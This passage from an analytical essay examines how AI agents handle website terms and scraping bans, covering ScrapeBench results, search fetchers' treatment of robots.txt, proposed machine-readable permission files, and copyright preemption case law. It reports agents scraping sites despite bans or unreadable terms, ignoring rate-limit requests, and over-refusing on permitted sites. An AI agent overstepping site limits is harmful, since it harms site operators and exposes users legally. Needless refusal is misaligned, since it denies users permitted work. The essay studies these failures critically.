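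Some of the links also led to the wrong page. For Microsoft's site, Claude received a link to a page about recycling rules. It noticed the mistake, reported that it could not check the real terms, and scraped the site anyway. On the site of Budget, the car rental company, the terms appeared only after the browser ran the page's JavaScript code. Claude could not read those terms either, but it declined a similar request, "erring on the side of caution". It guessed wrong both times, because Microsoft banned scraping and Budget did not.

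The agents' own explanations suggest a more basic error. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations and found a stated reason in 535. In 69.7% of those 535, the agent found no block in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as allowing scraping. Since agents gave no reason for the remaining violations, reliance on robots.txt is the stated reason for only about 30% of the whole sample. A model's stated reason may also differ from the actual cause of its behaviour.

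Agents argued in only about five of the 535 cases that the terms were not legally binding. They were therefore not applying the view that terms are binding only if someone has accepted them.

### How people compared

The researchers recruited 180 people in the United States and asked each to decide whether to scrape 15 websites. Pressing the "scrape" button only displayed a saved copy of the page. Each participant saw one version of the request, and the sites they saw either all had a ban or all had none.

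Imperial and colleagues' abstract describes human compliance as comparable to that of AI agents, but this is true only with the legal warning, when the six models averaged 61% and people 65.1%. On the plain request, people complied in nearly half of their decisions, while five of the models almost never did. With links, people still complied more often than every model.

People were also much more reluctant to scrape in general, refusing on 38.9% of the permitted sites after the plain request, 42.8% with links and 45.8% with the warning. Someone deciding by coin toss would comply with half the bans and wrongly refuse on half the permitted sites, so people's 48.9% compliance on the plain request is not strong evidence that they had recognised the bans. Claude and Gemini were far better at distinguishing banned sites from permitted ones once they had the text.

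It is less certain that links and warnings changed what people did. The study reports a highly significant rise in compliance, from 48.9% to 65.1%, but its test treated each participant's 15 decisions as independent, even though some people refused nearly everything and others almost nothing. By the study's own estimate of this clustering, the effective sample is less than a fifth of its apparent size. With that correction, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in eight.

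People who opened the terms complied 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who did not. Reading may have caused the difference, but cautious people are probably more likely both to read terms and to comply with them.

### What the benchmark counts as a violation

Fetching one landing page is a very mild form of scraping. A newspaper that bans automated collection for fear of losing its archive may still not mind if one reader's agent opens the front page. ScrapeBench records the same violation in either case. Its results therefore show whether agents notice a posted ban, but not how they would behave if asked to copy a whole archive.

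The benchmark also defines a ban broadly. GPT-5.2 classified the terms and was told to treat a general ban on copying or reproducing content as a ban on scraping. The researchers checked 15% of its labels by hand and agreed with 97.9% of the labels for the terms. This shows that GPT-5.2 applied the definition consistently, but someone who thinks a clause against republishing articles does not forbid opening them would count fewer violations.

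A court might not treat posted terms as binding on a visitor who never accepted them, and Imperial and colleagues do not claim that every violation they counted was unlawful. Their scoring also has no separate category for an agent that pauses to check with its user before fetching anything. Such an agent would count as compliant on a site with a ban and as over-refusing on a site without one.

The six models are no longer the newest from their developers. Newer ones may do better, particularly if their developers have trained them not to treat robots.txt as the final authority. The low scores reflect early 2026 and may not apply to every current agent.

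### What search agents do with a site's instructions

Many people encounter AI agents as search assistants, which fetch web pages to answer questions. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues studied these assistants between September and November 2026. They built test pages containing unique codes, asked AI services questions about the pages, and compared the answers with the requests that reached their servers.

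The companies have different policies on robots.txt. OpenAI states that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates its visits. Anthropic states that its bots respect the file and makes no exception for visits that a user has requested. xAI's documentation does not address the question.

The server records fit those policies. Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Chen and colleagues saw no such request from OpenAI's fetcher and none that they could attribute to xAI's, which presents itself as an ordinary browser. The test sites' robots.txt files allowed everything, so the experiment did not test whether Anthropic's fetcher obeys a block.

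OpenAI's reasoning resembles the view that an agent may do whatever its user may do. The robots.txt standard gives this some support, because it sets rules for crawlers and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. But the comparison with a user's own browser is weakened by the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. A browser does not normally share one user's pages with another. If a newspaper charges for each fetch, it may be paid once for an article used in a hundred answers.

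The services also largely ignored requests to slow down. A server that is overloaded or has received too many requests can tell a visitor how long to wait. Chen and colleagues sent such messages with a ten-second delay, and no service waited ten seconds before retrying. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry, OpenAI's retried too early in one test and not at all in the other, and xAI's sent several overlapping requests as usual. When a page was forbidden, Anthropic's and OpenAI's fetchers made one request and stopped, while xAI's made at least four.

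Most other companies do not publish a policy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documents on 30 prominent agents. The companies behind six of them stated that their crawlers respect robots.txt, while those behind 16 gave no clear account of how their agents treat the file or access websites. The review did not test the agents, so some without a clear policy may follow the file, and some whose companies promise to follow it may not. One product, Browser Use, was advertised as able to get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human".

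### Who should tell the agent

A deployer that has signed a licence has the clearest duty to tell the agent its terms. It accepted the limits in exchange for access, it has the text, and it writes the agent's instructions. Similarly, a restaurant that has promised its neighbours not to put out rubbish after ten at night should tell a new kitchen hand, and could hardly blame him for breaking the promise if it hadn't.

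The ScrapeBench results suggest that telling an agent the terms often works, at least for some models. A university that ran its own research agent could give it just the relevant limit from the licence, such as "Download no more than 100 articles per session", instead of the whole text. Better still, it could build the limit into the download tool, so the agent could not exceed it even if it misunderstood the instruction. Staufer and colleagues describe a business product, HubSpot's Breeze, that already constrains its agents mainly through the tools and user roles it permits.

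Some terms can be followed only by the deployer. If a contract forbids an AI company from storing the search results it buys, telling the model would achieve nothing, because the model usually has no control over what the company's servers keep.

This duty has practical limits. A large library has thousands of licences, and no one will want to summarise them all for software. Deployers also often buy agents from other companies. Staufer and colleagues point out that the company selling the platform cannot foresee every use, and the business using it cannot inspect the underlying model. A library could reduce that problem by running a trial with a limit of three articles and checking whether the agent stops there.

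The duty also does little to help the student if an AI company runs her agent, since that company has no licence terms to pass on. The university or the database provider would have to put the terms where her agent could find them.

#### The website

A website operator can state the site's rules once for every agent that visits, which takes much less work than asking each deployer to research every site. The operator also knows which rules matter to them. If their terms ban all scraping but their robots.txt allows it, they could fix the mismatch in a few minutes, provided they are willing either to block search engines too or to name the bots they want to exclude.

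Websites often make their terms hard for agents to find or read. Chen and colleagues found that none of the three services they tested most closely could read text that a page adds through JavaScript, as Budget's terms page does. Other sites block agents that identify themselves as agents. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tried to open the home pages of 555 merchant sites with two kinds of self-declared automated visitor. Neither could read the page at 105 of the sites, including 43% of the travel sites. A merchant that blocks bots, even for good reasons, can't expect them to have read its terms.

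A page that an agent can read may still leave out information the agent needs. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort that listed a nightly rate without mentioning tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether it could afford the stay. They assessed 330 online stores and found only 18 where an agent could work out the full price.

#### The model's maker

Imperial and colleagues suggest that model providers, rather than users, might be required to supply legal text and instructions like those in the study's more effective prompts. Most users will type something close to the plain request, and few could write a good legal warning. The longest terms in the experiment would take about 25,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and companies charge for. At the price the researchers list for Claude Opus 4.6, that is roughly 12 cents per site, which is modest but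 still a lot to pay for looking up one train.

Trusting whatever terms appear in an agent's prompt also creates a security problem, because someone could paste in false ones. A maker that supplied terms automatically would need to fetch them from the site itself and keep them up to date.

The maker's more important job is to correct general mistakes. It can train a model not to treat an open robots.txt as permission, and to notice when a document has been cut short. These fixes would reach every deployer at once. But the maker cannot supply a private licence that it has never seen, and a model trained to assume the worst about every missing document would refuse far too often.

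### Terms written for software

Several groups want websites to publish short files that software can read instead of pages of legal prose. The proposals cover different things, and an agent might need more than one.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json that sets rules for what an agent does on a page. A forum could let agents press "Post" up to ten times an hour, require a person's approval before an agent follows a link, or ask agents to put "_bot" at the end of their usernames. The file can also direct an agent to a separate channel built for software. A publisher could use the same format to limit downloads, and the student's agent could check the limit before it started.

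Nothing forces an agent to obey the file. Marro and colleagues expect many developers to cooperate if sites give them clear rules, just as the major search engines have followed robots.txt. Websites could then concentrate on blocking the agents that break the rules. Marro and colleagues concede that sites funded by advertising may not want this arrangement, since an agent that follows every rule still doesn't look at the advertisements.

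*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents.txt, a scheme in which the agent would also declare who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. The website would publish rules that vary with those answers. A library might allow slow reading by a student's agent but refuse bulk collection by a company. Bandara and colleagues prefer limits on speed to bans because they think an agent should inherit its user's access. The scheme is a design for a future web, and it would need a way to stop a company's crawler from claiming to be a student's agent.

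Really Simple Licensing deals with permission and payment. A group of publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025 and released version 1.0 that December. A line in robots.txt points to a file of licence terms written in XML, a common format for structured data. The terms might require a fee each time a crawler collects a page or an AI system uses it in an answer. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's search service rejected XML documents, so OpenAI would probably need separate software to read these licences.

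#### The IETF's two categories

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has two categories, training AI models and search, and a site can allow or disallow each. For example, "train-ai=n, search=y" means that the owner does not want its pages used for training but accepts search engines listing them. If a site leaves out a category, its preference for that category is unknown. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies.

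The group has struggled to agree on even this much. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an earlier draft failed its final review, and the group was "back to square one" that November. According to the IETF's minutes (2026), the group had removed many of the disputed terms by March 2026 but was making little progress between meetings. The August draft still carries a warning that it does not reflect a consensus.

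The student's project fits neither category. Her agent is not training a model, and the draft defines search as services that direct people to a page, not software that downloads the page for them. A publisher could disallow both uses without saying whether an agent may fetch forty articles for one reader. Keller and Thomson also let recipients decide whether to follow a preference.

#### A record for every clause

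The most ambitious proposal is Anumati, which Kadaboina (2026) designed for agents that use services run by other agents. He had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer accepted. It worked, but the median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. He thinks software could do better because it can check the relevant clause before every action.

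Anumati works in three steps:

1. The service publishes a numbered version of its policy, divided into separate clauses.
2. The visiting agent records, for every clause, whether it understands the clause and whether it disputes it. The service blocks any function governed by a clause that the agent disputes or does not understand.
3. Before each action, the agent records which clause applies, whether the clause permits the action, and why.

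The agent must go through the clauses again if the service changes its policy or the agent's developer changes its model or tools. That matters because services can work from old copies of a page. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's and xAI's answers could be a day or more out of date after a page changed.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent requested data from an analysis service whose policy banned profiling people's behaviour. The system blocked a request made for profiling and allowed one made for statistical analysis. Kadaboina has also published working code and used software to check that the basic rules hold in a limited set of situations. One of these rules is that no function runs before the agent has consented.

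The demonstration relied on the marketing agent to state its purpose truthfully. An agent profiling people could have written "statistical analysis" instead. An honest agent could also misread a clause, as agents did with many of the terms in ScrapeBench, and record that it had understood it. Anumati would leave better evidence of the mistake but would not prevent it.

Kadaboina cites six agents out of 30 in the AI Agent Index as evidence that agents are not honouring even basic signals. But that figure reflects only what companies had put in writing. Chen and colleagues' server records support his concern better, at least about OpenAI and xAI.

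His system would also change the user's legal position, because an agent that formally accepts each clause may well make a contract on its user's behalf. Users should know this before anyone installs the system for them.

### Why a confidential licence stays hidden

None of these formats can reveal a confidential licence, because each contains only what somebody has chosen to publish. They also usually describe a website's general rules, while a private licence often makes an exception to them. A newspaper's file might disallow AI training even though one AI company has paid for permission to train on its articles. An agent that had read only the file would wrongly conclude that the company may not do so. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that such an agreement would probably prevail over the public preference. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that working group participants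 raised the same issue.

A site may also welcome agents in its public file while its contract with a supplier forbids automated copying of certain pages. Unless the site adds that restriction to the file, an agent that follows the file can still violate the restriction.

A database's publisher may also have agreed different terms with every university, so one public file could not state them all. But Marro and colleagues' format lets individual pages carry their own rules, so the publisher could show each reader her university's limits after she logs in. It would not have to publish the contract or the price. The student needs to know how many articles she may download and whether she may use an agent, and the database could display both in one line.

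The same approach could work for the photograph that a picture agency licensed to a newspaper for a month. The newspaper could attach an expiry date to the image without disclosing anything else about the deal. But it may have little reason to do so, and the agency may not have asked it to.

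## Which private restrictions deserve respect

An AI agent may have little reason to comply with a restriction even when it has found and understood it. Suppose a hotel's standard terms forbid guests from posting bad reviews, and a guest asks her agent to post one. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 makes most such clauses void. An agent that obeyed a void clause would let the hotel suppress reviews in a way the Act was meant to prevent.

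Most restrictions agents encounter are harder to dismiss. They concern copying, and American courts disagree about how far copyright law lets website owners set their own rules on copying.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule called *preemption*. Because the Copyright Act is federal, it can make a website's ban on copying unenforceable, even against a visitor who clicked "I agree".

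Section 301 of the Act displaces a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work. A claim survives if it requires an *extra element* that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Courts disagree about whether a promise qualifies.

ProCD sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM, with a licence in the box that let consumers use the listings but not resell them. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy, put the listings online and charged for access. In *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that such licences are enforceable unless they are objectionable on grounds that apply to contracts in general. The court reasoned that copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only its parties. Its example, recounted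 in an article on the legal news site Mondaq, was a person who finds the disc in the street. The licence would not bind him, so ProCD's rights under it were not equivalent to copyright.

Law professor Guy Rub's *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google* counts more than 300 federal opinions on the question. Most courts roughly side with ProCD, but the Second Circuit does not. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying them in breach of its browsewrap terms. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it could not sue for infringement. The Second Circuit rejected its contract claim, holding that copyright law displaces what amounts only to a promise not to copy or distribute a work. The law firm Perkins Coie describes an earlier case in which the same court blocked a claim between two companies that had signed a software licence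 with each other. The Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal on 26 June 2023, according to SCOTUSblog, so the same ban on copying might be enforceable in Chicago but not in New York.

ProCD's reasoning is most convincing when most people are not parties to the contract. It is less convincing when the operator of a public website claims that everyone who views a page has agreed to the site's terms, because those terms would then bind nearly as many people as copyright does.

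### X's claim to other people's posts

*X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2024) was such a case. X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. Bright Data, which had just defeated Meta's contract claim, collected public posts from X and sold them. X argued that Bright Data had accepted the terms by using the site and opening an account in 2016.

Judge William Alsup assumed that a contract might exist and asked whether enforcing it would undermine copyright law. This is a different test from the one in section 301, because a contractual right can differ from copyright and still obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. He found three conflicts:

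1. X's users own their posts and give X only a *non-exclusive* licence, which carries no right to keep others from copying them. A photographer who posts a picture may want people to share it, but X's terms would let X stop them.
2. Copyright law permits *fair use*, which needs no permission or payment. X's terms would require both.
3. Copyright law leaves some material free for everyone, such as user names and very short comments. X's terms would fence it off.

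Alsup thought X wanted an owner's control over users' posts without an owner's responsibilities. If X had taken ownership of the posts, it could have lost its protection from liability for what users publish. He therefore dismissed the claims about copying and selling data.

A guest post on Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), praises Alsup for asking the right question and notes that very few courts have asked it about website terms. But the ruling came from one trial judge and does not bind others. Alsup was also not concerned with contracts that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length, and he thought a claim that really protected users' privacy might survive. He wrote that X's claim did not, because X was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" of posts by anyone who paid.

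In November 2024, Alsup issued a second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), again rejecting the copying claims but letting X pursue claims about access to its computers. X now alleged that scrapers made up only three to five percent of its traffic but 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site, and that the extra server capacity cost it more than $100 million a year. Alsup has not ruled on whether those figures are right. He compared X to a historian whose rival takes quotations and facts from his manuscript. The historian might sue if the rival gained access to the manuscript unlawfully, but copyright law gives him no remedy for the copying of facts.

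A ban on scraping can therefore fail as a ban on copying but still stand as a limit on how visitors use the servers. An agent that knew only of the first order and began sending X a thousand requests a minute would have overlooked that limit.

### What *Reddit v. Anthropic* decided

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. On 30 March 2026 a federal court sent it back to state court. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the court held that section 301 of the Copyright Act displaced none of Reddit's five state-law claims. The contract claim had an element that a copyright claim lacks, because Reddit's user agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's technical systems.

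That ruling settled which court would hear the case. The order includes a finding that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that such statements rest on allegations Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court in August. Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule.

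### Europe's two answers

PR Aviation ran a Dutch website where travellers could compare budget flights and book them for a commission. Ryanair sued the company for automatically taking data from the airline's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes.

The EU's Database Directive gives lawful users of a protected database some freedoms that no contract can remove, such as taking insubstantial parts of it. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that these freedoms do not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the EU's special database right. The owner of such a database may therefore restrict its use by contract as far as national law allows.

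The result is odd, because a company with no statutory right in its data can impose stricter terms than one whose data the Directive protects. It is also nearly the reverse of Alsup's reasoning. He counted the absence of copyright in a user name as a reason to strike down X's ban, whereas in *Ryanair* the absence of a statutory right left the company free to restrict use by contract. The European ruling still depends on a contract, so it does not help an owner against someone who never accepted its terms.

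European legislators have protected research more directly, mainly through three provisions on *text and data mining*. This means using software to analyse large amounts of text or data, for instance to find out how often trials of a drug report headaches.

| Provision | Who may rely on it | Permitted purpose | Can the owner's terms prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2019/790, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | Mining for scientific research | No, Article 7 makes such terms unenforceable |
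| EU Directive 2019/790, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Mining for any purpose | Yes, if the owner expressly reserves the right in an appropriate way |
| UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Computational analysis solely for non-commercial research | No, section 29A(5) makes such terms unenforceable |

The EU's research rule covers universities, their libraries and non-profit research institutes, and a subscription counts as lawful access for the people attached to them. The British rule depends instead on whether the purpose is commercial. A retired chemist with her own subscription could use it for a hobby project, but a university laboratory could not use it for a product it planned to sell.

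Under Article 4, owners who put material online should reserve their rights in a machine-readable form. Lawyers dispute whether a ban in ordinary prose counts as machine-readable, now that software can read prose.

These provisions are easier for an agent to apply than American preemption, because a legislature has already weighed the publisher's interests against the researcher's and written the result into law. A publisher that knows the law also can't reasonably expect researchers to obey the clause out of courtesy.

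### Lawful terms with doubtful purposes

Many contested terms are lawful. An airline may ban price comparison to keep customers from finding a cheaper rival, and a platform may ban scraping partly to avoid research that could embarrass it. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped its site to produce reports on hate speech. X blamed the reports for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech.

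Website owners can give good reasons for such bans. Bots cost money to serve, and Atkinson cites estimates that they generate 40 to 50 percent of internet traffic. Some owners also depend on selling access. Google and OpenAI pay to use Reddit's posts, and a competitor who can take them for free has little reason to pay. Bans can also protect users' privacy. Loeb & Loeb report that the New York judge in Reddit's suit against SerpApi gave particular attention to Reddit's deletion feature, which he thought helps people write candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. A scraped copy remains after the author deletes the original. A writer or photographer may also not want a machine trained on her work, even if it costs her nothing.

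The public-interest argument against private bans is that they can restrict access to information nobody owns. The Ninth Circuit warned in hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn that letting platforms decide who may use public data risks "information monopolies". Judge Alsup mentioned a scraper that collected inmates' court dates from a county jail's website to help journalists follow their cases. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes companies as trying to close off the internet and charge for access.

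How the owner treats the same material elsewhere can indicate which interest a ban serves. A platform that sells all its users' posts cannot easily claim that its ban protects those users. It may still have a fair claim to income, especially if it paid for the work, as a newspaper pays its reporters. The claim to control a work belongs mainly to the person who made it, so a photographer who bans copying on her own website has a stronger claim than a platform that bans copying of her pictures when she wants to allow it.

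The same clause may serve several purposes. "No scraping" covers both a company that copies a whole airline site every hour and a traveller whose agent checks four fares. The traveller's agent puts little load on the airline's servers, so the airline's remaining objection is mostly that she might buy a ticket from someone else. That is a weak reason for her agent to stop, even if she clicked "I agree". In her case, the ban would probably fail the proportionality test that Pattison and colleagues propose.

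### Who should judge

An agent that doubts a term could decide for itself that the term is illegitimate and ignore it, or it could report the conflict to its user or deployer and let them decide.

There is a good case for letting the agent decide whether a restriction applies. A competent human assistant does not ask her employer whether to follow a ban on reviews that is legally void. An agent may also know more law than its user, who might abandon a lawful project on hearing that it breaches a company's terms. If enough busy users did that, companies would in effect be making law through their websites, even if no agent refused a task.

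But the agent would often be deciding questions on which judges disagree. Reddit sued both Anthropic and SerpApi for unjust enrichment, alleging that the companies had bypassed Reddit's safeguards. The California court thought those allegations made the claim different from a copyright claim, but the New York court disagreed. An agent that picked the more convenient ruling could expose its user to a lawsuit without her knowing the risk. People who break rules they consider unjust can do so openly and accept the penalty. The agent has no money or liberty to lose, so the penalty would fall on someone who had not made the choice.

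Another danger is that the agent will reason its way to whatever conclusion its task requires. It will mostly question a term when that term blocks its task, and it can always find a plausible objection, such as that nobody reads these terms, the facts are free, or the company is protecting a monopoly. The ScrapeBench agents tended to treat an open robots.txt file as permission, which suggests that a convenient reason is often enough for an agent to proceed.

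An agent could check its reasoning by swapping the parties. If the student's agent concludes that a ban on robots is void, it could consider whether it would give the publisher the same advice. This may catch a lazy argument, but the model would be judging its own work.

Reporting gives the decision to someone who can get advice and whom a court can hold responsible. It does not make the decision impartial, because the user also wants the task finished and a deployer may earn money from finishing it. The user's approval is not enough if the harm would fall on other people, so the researcher who wants the patients' posts cannot waive the patients' privacy.

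The agent can reasonably proceed on its own when a statute plainly voids the term and it knows that the statute applies to the facts. When the argument rests on disputed case law, or on its own opinion of what is fair, it should report the problem. A useful report would quote the term, explain the doubt and suggest who could resolve it. Deployers can make some of these decisions in advance. For example, a newspaper's lawyers might approve collecting public court records despite a website's terms, so that the newspaper's agents don't have to interrupt a reporter every time.

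### Two versions of the student's project

Suppose first that the student wants to build a database of the doses and side effects reported in the articles and sell it to drug companies. Nobody owns these facts, and in Ticketmaster's suit against Tickets.com, the judge remarked that no one could complain if a secretary had copied the facts down by hand. The student could likewise take notes on the articles without infringing copyright, though the university might not let her use its subscription for business.

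Her agent would be copying the articles themselves, and she has much less legal protection for that. The ruling against X concerned mass terms imposed on the public, whereas the publisher and the university negotiated their licence. Publishers also often own the copyright in their articles, so enforcing the limit would not take control away from the authors the way X's terms did. Britain's research rule excludes commercial projects, and an EU publisher can opt out of Article 4. Fair use might still protect some of the copying in the United States, but the agent should not risk her business on that possibility. It should stop and tell her that she probably needs a licence from the publisher.

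Now suppose she is a doctoral student at a British university who wants to use software to measure how reports of one side effect have changed over thirty years. The library's licence bans robots. If the research is non-commercial, section 29A probably makes that ban unenforceable to the extent that it stops her from making the copies she needs. A publisher that offers the same articles through a separate mining service could argue that the ban restricts only her method.

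The agent cannot tell from her request whether the exception applies. It should ask who is paying for the research, what she will do with the results, and whether she wants to analyse the articles or just collect them to read, because section 29A covers only copies made for computational analysis. The exception does not allow her to transfer the copies to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission, so she could lose its protection if the agent stores them on an AI company's servers. A program on the university's own computers would be safer. She would also have to check the separate database right, which section 29A does not override.

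If her answers fit, the agent can tell her that the ban on robots is probably unenforceable for this project. It should still suggest that she warn the library before starting, since the publisher's security system may block the campus whatever her reason for downloading. When the database blocks article 201, the agent should stop. Section 29A does not require the publisher to supply the article, nor does it allow her to get around the block. But a librarian could cite it when asking the publisher to raise the limit.
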